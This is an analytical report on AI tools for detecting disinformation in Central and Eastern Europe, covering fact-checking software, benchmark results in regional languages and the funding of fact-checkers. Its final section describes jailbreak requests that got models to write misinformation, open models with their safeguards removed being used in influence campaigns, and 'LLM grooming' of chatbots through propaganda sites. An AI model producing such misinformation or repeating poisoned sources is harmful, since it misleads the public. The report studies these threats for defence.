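Full Fact says more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use its tools every day. The tools work in only three languages, which the software company Wbcom Designs lists as English, French and Arabic. A Romanian fact-checker could use them to follow English-language media, but not Romanian television. The results in Arabic suggest what adding another language could achieve. After Full Fact introduced the tools to 25 organisations, those organisations published over 200 checks of claims found with them, or about eight each, though some might have found the same claims anyway.

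The EU funds much of the work on smaller languages. The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava runs a project called DisAI with German, Greek and Danish partners. The partners research claim matching together and aim to make such tools available for languages with little training data, such as Slovak, according to CORDIS's *Badania nad sztuczną inteligencją mogą pomóc nam ograniczyć fałszywe wiadomości*. The project also trains researchers. According to Rīga Stradiņš University, the PROMPT tools analyse text in eight languages, including Latvian, and can show how disinformation actors insert misleading content into Wikipedia.

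Newsrooms can look for such tools in *Tools for Countering Disinformation*, a catalogue from the European Digital Media Observatory, which connects fact-checkers and researchers. The catalogue lets them choose tools by type of content, role and form of access, but a listing is not evidence that a tool works well.

Tests by working journalists would be more useful. Staff of the news agency AFP, Deutsche Welle and the European Broadcasting Union wrote *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) for the EU project vera.ai, which develops verification tools. They brought newsroom experience to the test, but AFP was a partner in the project, so the evaluation is not independent.

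### Cipher, and what it found in Alberta

Cipher (Countering Influence through Pattern Highlighting and Evolving Responses) is a Canadian system whose developers hope to bring it to the Baltic countries and eventually Ukraine. The University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain, CAIDAC, and the Canadian Institute* explains that civil society groups wanted such a tool but lacked the expertise to build it. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina and Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta led the project. In October 2025 they and Cody Buntain turned the project into a company, which uses its own language models, according to BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism*.

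Like the monitoring systems described earlier, the software collects public posts and articles, groups them into narratives and looks for signs of coordination. It then applies "personas", models that encode experts' assumptions about particular actors, tactics and subjects. Human analysts review the results, checking the quality of the sources, the strength of the evidence and whether there are other possible explanations. Kolga, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and National Unity Under Threat*, stress that the personas support interpretation and do not attribute campaigns automatically. Their description of the method gives no error rates.

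The best evidence of time saved comes from one user of Cipher, Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring group DisinfoWatch. He said that an analysis that usually took half a day to a day now took a few hours, and he called the tool "scarily accurate" in The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*. Kolga has 20 years of experience, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he also contributes expertise to Cipher and has written reports with McQuinn. Nobody has published a comparison with analysts who worked without the tool.

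The overseer matters because some claims don't fit a true-or-false label. Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026) reports that in February Cipher flagged a Russian outlet's claim that Alberta was moving towards independence. The newspaper called this factually incorrect because no process of separation was under way. But "moving towards" was partly a prediction, and the province later scheduled a referendum for 19 October on whether to advance such a process.

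The report by Kolga and colleagues, published in May, found that foreign actors were exploiting Alberta's separatist movement but had not created it. From December 2025 to April 2026, the Canadian section of the pro-Russian Pravda network carried 67 articles about "Alberta", "Albertans" or "51st state", against 14 mentions of Ontario. These figures exaggerate the difference because Donald Trump's phrase "51st state" refers to all of Canada. A province with a movement seeking a referendum would also attract more coverage than a province without such a movement.

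Later statements conflict on who was most active. McQuinn told BetaKit that most disinformation about Alberta now came from the United States. But in August, Kanygin (2026) reported in *Russian-linked actors stoking division in Alberta separation debate, research says* that Russian-linked participants accounted for the vast majority of influence attempts in the team's data. The team may have counted different things, since it describes the American activity as mostly open and the Russian as covert. Cipher also analysed only Russian campaigns as late as February, and a system designed to find one country's operations will tend to find more of that country's than of others'.

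Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist whose laboratory is developing its own detection platform, told BetaKit that he was wary of giving one technology authority over what is true. He argued that people set its parameters, and that commercial interests or government influence could shape them. Cipher's reliance on human reviewers only partly answers this concern, because the company helps choose them. The system's developers are training it to recognise the same narratives in Russian, but have not announced a Baltic or Ukrainian user.

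### Who pays the fact-checkers?

Fact-checkers have to pay for these tools while many are losing income. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays outside organisations to check posts. Early in 2025, nearly 160 projects took part, about a third of those active worldwide. According to a survey cited in Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), participants received on average about 45% of their revenue from Meta. The company then ended the programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections.

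Fact-checkers elsewhere fear that they will be next. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that Meta has begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Notes reached 3% of flagged posts on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X, and Meta's own Oversight Board warned that they cannot replace professional fact-checking. If Meta made the same change in Central and Eastern Europe, fact-checkers there could lose a major customer.

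Most fact-checkers are surviving, but many have fewer staff. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 62% had gained readers in 2025, but 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found that more than a third had cut staff, and counted about 4% fewer projects than a year earlier. Three times as many projects closed as opened in 2025, according to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026). Automation looks attractive in these conditions, but finding more suspicious claims is of little use to an organisation that lacks the staff to investigate them.

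Grants have replaced Meta as fact-checkers' largest source of revenue, at 46.2% on average. Grants can come from foundations as well as governments, so this figure does not measure dependence on the state, but many of the tools do rely on public money. The governments of Canada and Alberta have both funded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supported Cipher. The federal government has an obvious interest in whether Alberta leaves Canada. There is no evidence that it influenced the findings, but a separatist has reason to ask whether it did. The same question would arise if a ministry in Warsaw or Chișinău paid for a tool that monitored its opponents.

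Private money also creates conflicts of interest. Google, for example, gave Debunk.org €315,000, and fact-checkers often have to criticise platforms. Debunk.org now also sells courses and accepts donations. Gwara Media says that the International Fact-Checking Network examined its finances and confirmed that politicians do not fund it. Ukrainians who distrust the government could still mistake Perevirka for a government service because the state centre has recommended it.

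The network requires its members to disclose their funding, so readers can see who funds them. Readers can much less easily find out which claims a fact-checker did not check, and whether the reason was the funder, the software or a lack of time.

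## How accurate are the models in the region's languages?

Language models identify people, places and events in the region's languages fairly well, and the best ones score about 0.7 on judging a text's stance. They are much worse at naming the persuasion techniques a text uses. In two 2025 competitions covering Ukrainian Telegram posts and texts in five Slavic languages, no system reached an F1 score of 0.5 on that task. Models often do worse in Russian and in small languages than in English, but most of the tests are too small to show by how much.

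### Five models and a damaged pipeline

NATO StratCom COE in Riga has published two recent tests. In one, published in December 2025 in *AI in Support of StratCom*, Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues gave five models 19 English and four Latvian news articles about damage to Balticconnector, a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. The models received instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and were not fine-tuned.

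The "narrative detection" task required models to map a news story, not find a hostile storyline. Each model had to list the actors, places and events, connect them and identify the turning points. In English, the models found most of the important names but also listed trivial details. GPT-4.0, for example, listed a "regular news briefing" alongside the Finnish president. It also sometimes labelled Russia as a location instead of an actor, and in Latvian several models did the same with NATO and the EU. A monitoring system that makes this mistake could miss claims about what NATO is doing. GPT-4.0 also found only one turning point in each Latvian article, while human readers found several.

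Barbu and colleagues describe these results in words and give no scores. They also acknowledge that the importance rankings may be biased, because the human reviewers checked the models' rankings instead of first making their own.

The other two tasks, identifying topics and sentiment, have numerical results. For topics, a model had to pick the right ones from a list that included decoys, and the researchers counted how many of its choices matched an expert's. For sentiment, it had to name an entity, an aspect of it that the article only implied, and whether the article treated that aspect positively, negatively or neutrally. A reviewer accepted the answer only if every part made sense. The table gives F1 scores for topics, calculated from the published counts, and the share of sentiment answers that reviewers accepted.

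| Model | Topics, English | Topics, Latvian | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 80 of 85 (94%) |
| Mistral Large | 0.72 | 0.55 | 117 of 123 (95%) | 223 of 314 (71%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | 0.26 | 66 of 89 (74%) | 109 of 127 (86%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 72 of 81 (89%) | 109 of 131 (83%) |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 71 of 99 (72%) | 197 of 224 (88%) |

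Every model did much worse at assigning topics in Latvian. Mistral Nemo, for example, assigned "Cultural Heritage Preservation" to an article about the pipeline. Barbu and colleagues nevertheless call the Latvian results "slightly weaker", partly because their reviewer found many of the topics that didn't match the expert's reasonable. The expert had assigned only 22 topics to the four Latvian articles, so a few different choices would change the scores considerably.

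On sentiment, three of the five models did better in Latvian than in English, which does not fit the study's conclusion that models lag in small languages. But the scores in the two languages are not really comparable, because two reviewers judged the English answers, only one judged the Latvian, and there was no fixed list of correct answers. The percentages therefore measure precision, the share of a model's answers that were correct, and do not show what it missed. GPT-4.0 had the best percentage in Latvian partly because it gave so few answers. Mistral Large gave nearly three times as many correct answers, but also 91 wrong ones, many from a single article in which it applied the same pattern to every event.

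The researchers also criticise the models for miscalculating a topic's significance, which is the total weight of its keywords divided by the maximum possible weight, times ten. But their worked example is unclear. Its six keywords have a total weight of 16, and each can score at most 3, so the maximum should be 18 and the result 8.9. The example gives 8.0, which would be right if the maximum were 20. The instructions may therefore have caused some of the models' errors.

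The choice of articles limits the study more than any of these details. Barbu and colleagues excluded tabloids and highly partisan media to reduce bias, so they tested the models on sober reports of one incident. The texts used in information operations are usually angrier, shorter and less careful.

### Stance in English, Lithuanian and Russian

The Riga centre's study of April 2026 is closer to everyday monitoring. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues took their texts, about 1,000 in each language, from Lithuanian news outlets and social media comments. These were the best scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

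| Language | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.703 ± 0.132 |
| Lithuanian | 0.717 ± 0.046 | 0.787 ± 0.098 |
| Russian | 0.695 ± 0.138 | 0.676 ± 0.040 |

Google's Gemma 2, one of the small fine-tuned models that beat a prompted GPT-4.1, usually scored best on stance. The ranking of the languages looks clear for stance, but on sentiment the models scored higher in Lithuanian than in English.

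The researchers' intervals are too wide to support their conclusion that Russian "consistently" had the weakest results. The Russian stance score could lie anywhere from 0.557 to 0.833, a range that includes both the English and the Lithuanian scores. The true English score might be higher than the Russian one, but this test cannot establish that.

The interval is so wide because the researchers ran each training three times with different random starting points, and the Russian results varied a lot. With the usual formula for three runs, scores of about 0.64, 0.70 and 0.75 would produce an interval of this size. A team that fine-tunes a model for Russian should train several versions and test each one, because a single attempt might turn out well or badly by luck.

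The intervals reflect how much the training varied, but not how much the scores would change with a different set of texts. If the researchers tested on 200 texts per language, for example, the choice of texts alone would add roughly ±0.06. The scores are also the best from many combinations of model, method and training language, and choosing the best combination after the test tends to overstate how well it would do on new material.

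It is also unclear which stances the models get wrong. The stance score is a weighted F1, which gives common labels more weight than rare ones. If most texts took no side on NATO, a model could score well while missing many of the hostile ones. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues set out to compare accuracy for Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States and China, but published no separate scores for each. They report that texts favouring Ukraine usually opposed Russia. A model may rely on this pattern and misjudge, say, a Lithuanian who supports NATO but wants less aid for Kyiv.

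### Do Russian posts produce 300 more errors?

The study translates its scores into a warning for a team that processes 1,000 Russian posts a day. It says that the gap would cause "300+ additional misclassified items compared to English". If one treats the F1 scores as accuracy, which is only roughly right, the calculation is:

Errors in Russian: 1,000 × (1 − 0.695) = 305

Errors in English: 1,000 × (1 − 0.760) = 240

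Additional errors in Russian: 305 − 240 = 65

The study apparently reported the total number of errors as the difference. It also puts the gap at up to 9 percentage points, but the best scores differ by 6.5 points. The 9 may be a relative figure, since 0.695 is about 9% lower than 0.760. An official who relied on the warning would think the Russian system made more than twice as many mistakes as the English one, when the scores suggest it made about a quarter more.

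The study then gives a hypothetical example of a missed campaign. During a military exercise, a dashboard flags 847 English posts hostile to NATO, and analysts respond. Another 1,200 hostile posts circulate in Russian, but the system classifies only 680 of them correctly "due to the 9% performance gap". Nobody notices the coordination, and two weeks later polls show that attitudes have shifted.

Over 1,200 posts, a gap of 9 percentage points would account for only 108 of the 520 that the system misses. At the study's best Russian score, the system would have classified about 834 posts correctly, rather than 680. Even 680 should have been enough for an alert, given that 847 English posts were. A monitoring team can notice a campaign without catching every post, so a moderate loss of accuracy on single posts may matter little when there are hundreds of them. It matters more for small campaigns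 and for the people whose posts the system misjudges. The shift in the polls is invented too, so the scenario is not evidence that missed posts change opinions.

Some of the study's recommendations are still sound. It advises organisations to test their tools separately in each language and to have people review more of the Russian results, for example 50% more. Its advice to adjust alert thresholds for Russian "to compensate for under-detection" is riskier. An F1 score does not show whether the Russian errors are mostly false alarms, and if they are, a lower threshold would add to them.

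### Naming the technique

Some tools try to identify the persuasion techniques in a text, such as appeals to fear or attacks on an opponent's reputation. Researchers compare these tools in "shared tasks", competitions in which every team's system labels the same texts without seeing the correct answers. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, and online texts in Russian. Systems first had to decide whether a paragraph contained any of 25 techniques, and then name the ones it contained.

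The best systems scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on the yes-or-no question. How impressive this is depends on how many paragraphs contained a technique. If a share *p* of them did, a program that always answered yes would have a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so that:

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | F1 for always answering yes | Best F1, yes or no | Best F1, naming the techniques |
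|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 735 of 1,361 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Croatian | 34 of 74 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Polish | 462 of 729 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Russian | 444 of 590 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Slovene | 157 of 487 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The Russian result of 0.87 is barely above the 0.86 that a program would have scored without reading the texts. The Slovene result is about as high, but such a program would have scored only 0.49 in Slovene, so the best system there had clearly learned something. The Croatian score is notable because the organisers supplied no Croatian training texts, though with only 74 paragraphs it could be partly luck.

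When systems had to name the techniques, their scores fell by roughly half or more. Piskorski and colleagues write that performance remains "below usable levels" even for the easier techniques. An analyst could still use the output as a suggestion, but not to measure how often a channel appeals to fear.

A Ukrainian competition had a similar result. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes its 9,557 Telegram posts, which media experts had labelled by hand. Twenty-two teams submitted systems. The winner scored 0.49 for naming the manipulation techniques and 0.64 for finding the manipulative passage, according to the organisers' announcement (UNLP, 2025).

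The two competitions also test the Riga centre's advice to fine-tune a small model. The advice held up well in the Ukrainian one, where Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025), in *Hidden Persuasion*, came second in naming techniques with a fine-tuned Gemma 2, from the model family that did best in Riga. But in the Slavic competition, a team that only wrote prompts for two commercial OpenAI models came first in four of the five languages on macro F1, which gives rare and common techniques equal weight. The team split the 25 definitions between two prompts so that the models would not have to handle them all at once. Fine-tuned models did better on the measure that favours common techniques.

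The amount of labelled text probably explains part of this. The Ukrainian organisers supplied thousands of posts, while the Slavic organisers supplied at most 363 new training paragraphs per language, though teams could add older collections. A ministry with few labelled examples may therefore do better with a good prompt, at least at first.

More recent work on the subject has not produced much higher scores. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on sorting sentences into six broad strategies instead of 25 techniques. The best F1 was 0.40 in Bulgarian, 0.36 in Polish and 0.28 in Russian. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model for each language to recognise the individual techniques. The Polish model scored 0.61 for appeals to values and 0.59 for loaded language, but zero for slogans. The Russian model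 scored zero for most techniques. It was trained on about 1,600 sentences, against roughly 3,000 for each of the others, which the researchers suggest may explain its low scores.

Even a tool that detected persuasion techniques perfectly would not solve the defenders' problem, because it would flag much of ordinary politics. Annotators found at least one technique in about half of all sentences in the Bulgarian and Polish debates.

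### Narratives that nobody states

A narrative is often harder to detect than a technique because the author may never state it. A Telegram post might list the prices of a minister's watches and leave readers to conclude that Ukraine's leaders are getting rich from the war. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) found that such messages could have little in common with a written description of the narrative they supported, so methods that compare the meaning of the two texts were unsuitable. Results were much better when the researchers gave a language model several labelled examples that showed the implied connection.

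A monitoring system that relies on embeddings alone may assign a post to the wrong group, or treat it as noise, if the post only hints at a narrative.

Tests in the region's languages are often very small. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) extends its method to other languages, including Bulgarian, with 35 documents, and Russian, with 32. It runs the model once on each document, instead of five times as in its main experiments, and describes this part as exploratory. With so few documents, a single mistake changes the accuracy in either language by about three percentage points.

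The PROMPT project, whose tools Rīga Stradiņš University helped develop, tested several models on a more ambitious form of labelling in eight languages, without training examples. *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* (Hul, 2025) describes the experiment. For each post from EUvsDisinfo, an EU database of Russian disinformation, the models filled in more than 20 fields, including the narrative, the emotions the post evoked, its rhetorical figures and whether its claims were verifiable.

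Hul reports three problems. Providers of commercial models charge per request, so processing millions of posts could cost thousands of euros. The models were also too slow for real-time monitoring. The most serious problem for accuracy was unreliable labelling: the same post sometimes received different labels on different runs, and some models returned labels that were not on the list.

The team responded by using smaller models and asking fewer questions. Asking fewer questions helps because each extra field is another chance for error. If a model got each field right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would complete about 12% of 20-field records without a mistake (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), compared with 59% of five-field records.

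The team also compared the models' majority votes with its own manual checks, especially in less common languages. Hul's account gives no accuracy scores, so it does not show in which of the eight languages the models worked best. A sample of known disinformation also cannot show how often the models would wrongly label genuine posts as disinformation. Agreement between models would not show that their labels are correct, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes.

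### When the experts disagree

All these scores compare a model's labels with human labels, but trained people often label the same text differently. Two careful annotators could disagree about the invented villager in the earlier example, who asked why NATO had to hold exercises so close to home. One might read the question as opposition to NATO, the other as fear of war with no view on the alliance.

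Researchers measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. For another competition, described in *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators chose from a list of narratives about the war in Ukraine and climate change. Their overall alpha was 0.462, below the recommended minimum of 0.667. At that alpha, if two annotators would disagree on 50 out of 100 decisions by chance, they actually disagreed on about 27.

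Some of the disagreement arises because the categories overlap. The list included "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy", "Negative Consequences for the West" and "Amplifying war-related fears", and an article claiming that sanctions will ruin Europe could fit all three. Disagreement also arises because some labels depend on context. Annotators of the 2026 corpus of persuasion techniques found straw man arguments hard to detect because they had to remember what the opponent had said, perhaps many paragraphs earlier. They also found changes of subject difficult, since the new subject may be relevant in a complex debate.

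Annotators' political views could also affect the labels, since someone who thinks a criticism of Ukraine is fair is less likely to label it "Discrediting Ukraine". More training can make annotators apply a definition consistently, but it does not make the definition neutral.

Most projects resolve disagreements between annotators before testing a model. In the Riga study, annotators discussed disputed texts until they reached a consensus, and in the competitions a curator chose or corrected the labels. This removes careless mistakes, but it also turns a difficult judgement into a single "correct" answer. Suppose two experts disagree on 20 of 100 posts, and a curator sides with each of them ten times. Each expert would agree with the final labels on 90 posts. A model that judged exactly like one of the experts would also score 90%, and the other 10% would not be a failure to understand the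 language.

The Riga study does not report how often its annotators disagreed at first, so the model's stance score of 0.76 is hard to interpret. If experts working alone would score about 0.8 against the final labels, the model is nearly as good as they are, but if they would score 0.95, it is much worse.

Disagreement between annotators can also distort comparisons between languages. In the SemEval competition, annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.642 for Bulgarian, 0.415 for Russian and 0.388 for English. A model could therefore score lower in Russian than in Bulgarian because the Russian labels were less consistent, even if it handled both languages equally well.

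Researchers could test the model more fairly by publishing how often the experts agreed with each other alongside the model's score, and by keeping each annotator's original labels. They could then score the model separately on the posts where all the experts agreed, since errors on those posts are the ones that should worry a government.

### What about newer models?

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Kula and Tamajka tested in June 2026. It did well on the Polish disinformation described earlier, but an older open model beat it at recognising verifiable claims in Bulgarian.

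GPT-5.2 found 98% of the Bulgarian texts that contained a verifiable claim, but it also flagged nearly half of those that did not. The cause seems to be that it used a broader definition of "verifiable" than the annotators, rather than any difficulty with Bulgarian. A clearer prompt or a few examples might have fixed this. The smaller of the two Llama models in the same test had the opposite problem: it found only 39% of the claims but wrongly flagged few other texts.

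Models released since then may process Lithuanian or Bulgarian better, but their classifications of content as hostile to NATO won't necessarily match an agency's. Their training data may also include public test sets, which would inflate their scores. Kula and Tamajka avoided this problem in their small Slovak test by using claims that appeared after the models' release.

These results omit several conditions that matter in practice. There are no scores for Romanian or Estonian. The test sets contain far more persuasion or disinformation than an ordinary feed, which inflates precision. The researchers scored single texts, while an analyst needs to know whether a system finds a whole campaign in time. They also tested general models rather than the finished products that Osavul and other suppliers sell to governments.

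An agency could fill some of these gaps by testing models on posts it has collected, including a random sample of those its system did not flag. Two native speakers would label each post independently, without seeing the model's answer. The agency would need about 730 test posts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between English and Russian in the Riga study.

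## Can attackers evade or corrupt the defenders' models?

Attackers can evade detectors that look for copied text by using a language model to reword the same message many times. They can also get chatbots that search the web to cite their sites, mainly on obscure subjects. There is much less evidence that they have changed what models learn in training. Evasion and corruption need different solutions, because evasion hides a campaign from monitoring systems, while corruption puts false information into the answers defenders rely on.

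### Fake accounts that don't copy one another

In the earlier invented example, copy detection would not link post 4, about a grandfather who buried two brothers, to the near-identical posts. A language model can now write posts like post 4 for hundreds of invented people, each with their own life story and way of speaking, and can reply to real users. Clustering by meaning may still find these posts, but it would group them with the sincere posts they imitate.

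Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia sent eight models requests designed to get past their safeguards and counted how often each produced misinformation. The most resistant model did so for about 6% of requests, and an open model whose safety training had been deliberately removed did so for 80%. Two ordinary models did so for more than 70%, so their safeguards offered little protection.

These figures show that models will write false material, but not that detectors would miss it or that readers would believe it. The study also describes a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine. The campaign supposedly reached 85,000 people, but it is unclear whether it was real or simulated, so its results are weak evidence of what such systems can achieve.

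Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia advise defenders to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging single posts. A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports this. A French advertising agency used Anthropic's model, Claude, to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, adjusting the politics and tone to each audience. This variation did not hide the sites' common owner, because the agency had registered the domains within a ten-week period and hosted the sites together. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

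Behavioural evidence can also become less reliable. Anthropic found that a Turkish company's platform, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters, ran about a thousand fake accounts. It made each account look genuine for a while before using it. A monitoring team that treats new accounts as suspicious would have missed them at first.

### Campaigns that run with few people

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used AI agents for every stage of their campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating messages. These are the most automated campaigns exposed so far, and they do not come from Russia. The agents ran on open Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards turned off. Much of this account comes from unnamed American officials, and the reporters call the campaigns "crude".

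According to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, one of the Israeli groups, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave AI agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, publicly called this defensive research and said the agents' comments had not been very successful.

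This shows that such an attack is possible, but not that one has happened in Central and Eastern Europe. Reporters exposed the Moldovan network by joining it as paid recruits. If Russian operators adopted the method, investigators could lose one of their best sources, because a campaign run by AI agents might not need recruits. Investigators would then have to rely more on tracing purchases of accounts, servers and software.

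Automation also doesn't solve the attackers' old problem of getting people to read their material. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told EUvsDisinfo that AI had brought "evolution rather than revolution", because even a convincing article reaches nobody without a way to distribute it. He added that operators who use models to correct their English often make new mistakes. In 2024 one Russian operation accidentally posted the model's refusal to write as a 57-year-old Jewish man.

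### What the AI companies see

Social media platforms see a campaign once it is public. The company whose model the operators use may see it earlier, while they are still planning and writing, but usually can't follow it after publication.

A model's developer can see evidence that an outside monitoring team could not get. Anthropic removed four accounts belonging to people who supplied Russian state media. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated them, so a single story seemed to have several independent sources, but Anthropic could see that one person was producing the text. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the 2025 election.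 The one Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" was flattering to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. At least three of the listed experts belonged to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and none of the three had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at countries including Poland and Germany, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000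 followers. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the six-category Breakout Scale.

A detector that looks for AI-written text would have missed most of this, because OpenAI's models did not write the institute's articles. The same is true of a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operators ran mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Local employees wrote much of its research in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they were working for.

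The companies' reports cover only some of the campaigns. When operators download an open model and run it on their own computers, as in the Iranian and Chinese cases, no AI company sees their requests. Even on their own services, the companies sometimes rely on tips to find misuse. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with tips, one from investigators of the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for misuse, so its cases cannot show whether misuse is growing.

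Most of the operations in these reports reached few real people, partly because the companies stopped some of them early, so their low reach doesn't show how far they would have spread otherwise. The operations with the widest reach used state radio and television, which already had audiences before they used AI. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that the campaigns' effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

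### Two routes into a chatbot's answer

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 182 domains and subdomains and found them awkward for people to use. Mezha reports that the group took this as a sign that the sites were meant for AI systems, not human readers.

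Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation has warned about it, according to Ukrinform's *AI manipulation*. The explanation is plausible, but the sites' bad design is weak evidence of intent, because an operator who needed to impress a sponsor with large numbers might build them the same way.

The articles can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or live retrieval. In the first case, a developer collects the pages and trains a new model on them, and months later the model may repeat a claim without citing any source. In the second, the chatbot searches the web after the user asks a question and writes an answer from some of the results. An article published in the morning could appear in an answer that afternoon, and blocking the site would remove it just as quickly. A citation found through search is therefore not evidence that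 anyone has corrupted the model's training.

Researchers have to switch off search to test the training route. The government-funded Institute of the Estonian Language did this for a benchmark released in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, it asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian narratives, and the questions were neutral, biased or manipulative. AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models* adds that the models answered in English, Estonian and Russian without outside help. Anthropic's Claude models came first, and those of the French company Mistral were in the bottom third. The grader was itself a Claude model and could have favoured other Claude models, although Estonian disinformation experts had checked its judgement.

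The benchmark shows that models differ but does not explain why. A model might repeat a Russian claim because it learned from the Pravda network or from ordinary Russian websites, or because it tends to agree with the person asking. A test of 27 open models by the Ukrainian newsroom Texty and the research organisation OpenBabylon has the same limitation. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports that the worst model spread disinformation in nearly a third of its answers.

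Ordinary Russian text may be the larger problem. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that Russian law suppresses views that differ from the state's on subjects such as the war, so Russian-language pages on them mostly reflect the state's position. The developers therefore removed Russian material on such subjects from the training data, along with the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions. This reduces the risk that the model will repeat propaganda, but it might also make the model worse at recognising it. A monitoring team would want to test for that.

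Some models repeat state narratives without any outside attack. An audit described in The Kyiv Independent tested six AI models in three languages on seven facts about the war. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of seven answers in Russian (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. The difference between the languages suggests a decision by the company rather than contamination from the web.

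### How often do chatbots repeat the claims?

Estimates range from one answer in twenty to one in three, mainly because the researchers asked different questions. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the highest estimate, which ITC.ua (2025) reports in detail. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged it a few months later. The British think tank Demos carried out the most recent audit, and Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports the results.

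| Audit | Models | Questions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false narratives | 34% repeated the claim, 18% gave no answer, 48% refuted it |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts in English, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited the Pravda network |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 50 narratives in English, French and German | 17% served the propaganda, 31% did not mention that the source was under sanctions, 52% rejected or refuted the claim |

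The peer-reviewed study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The study's own test was small, with ten prompts about narrow claims and three about well-known ones. The researchers put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 32 times in all, from Britain and Switzerland.

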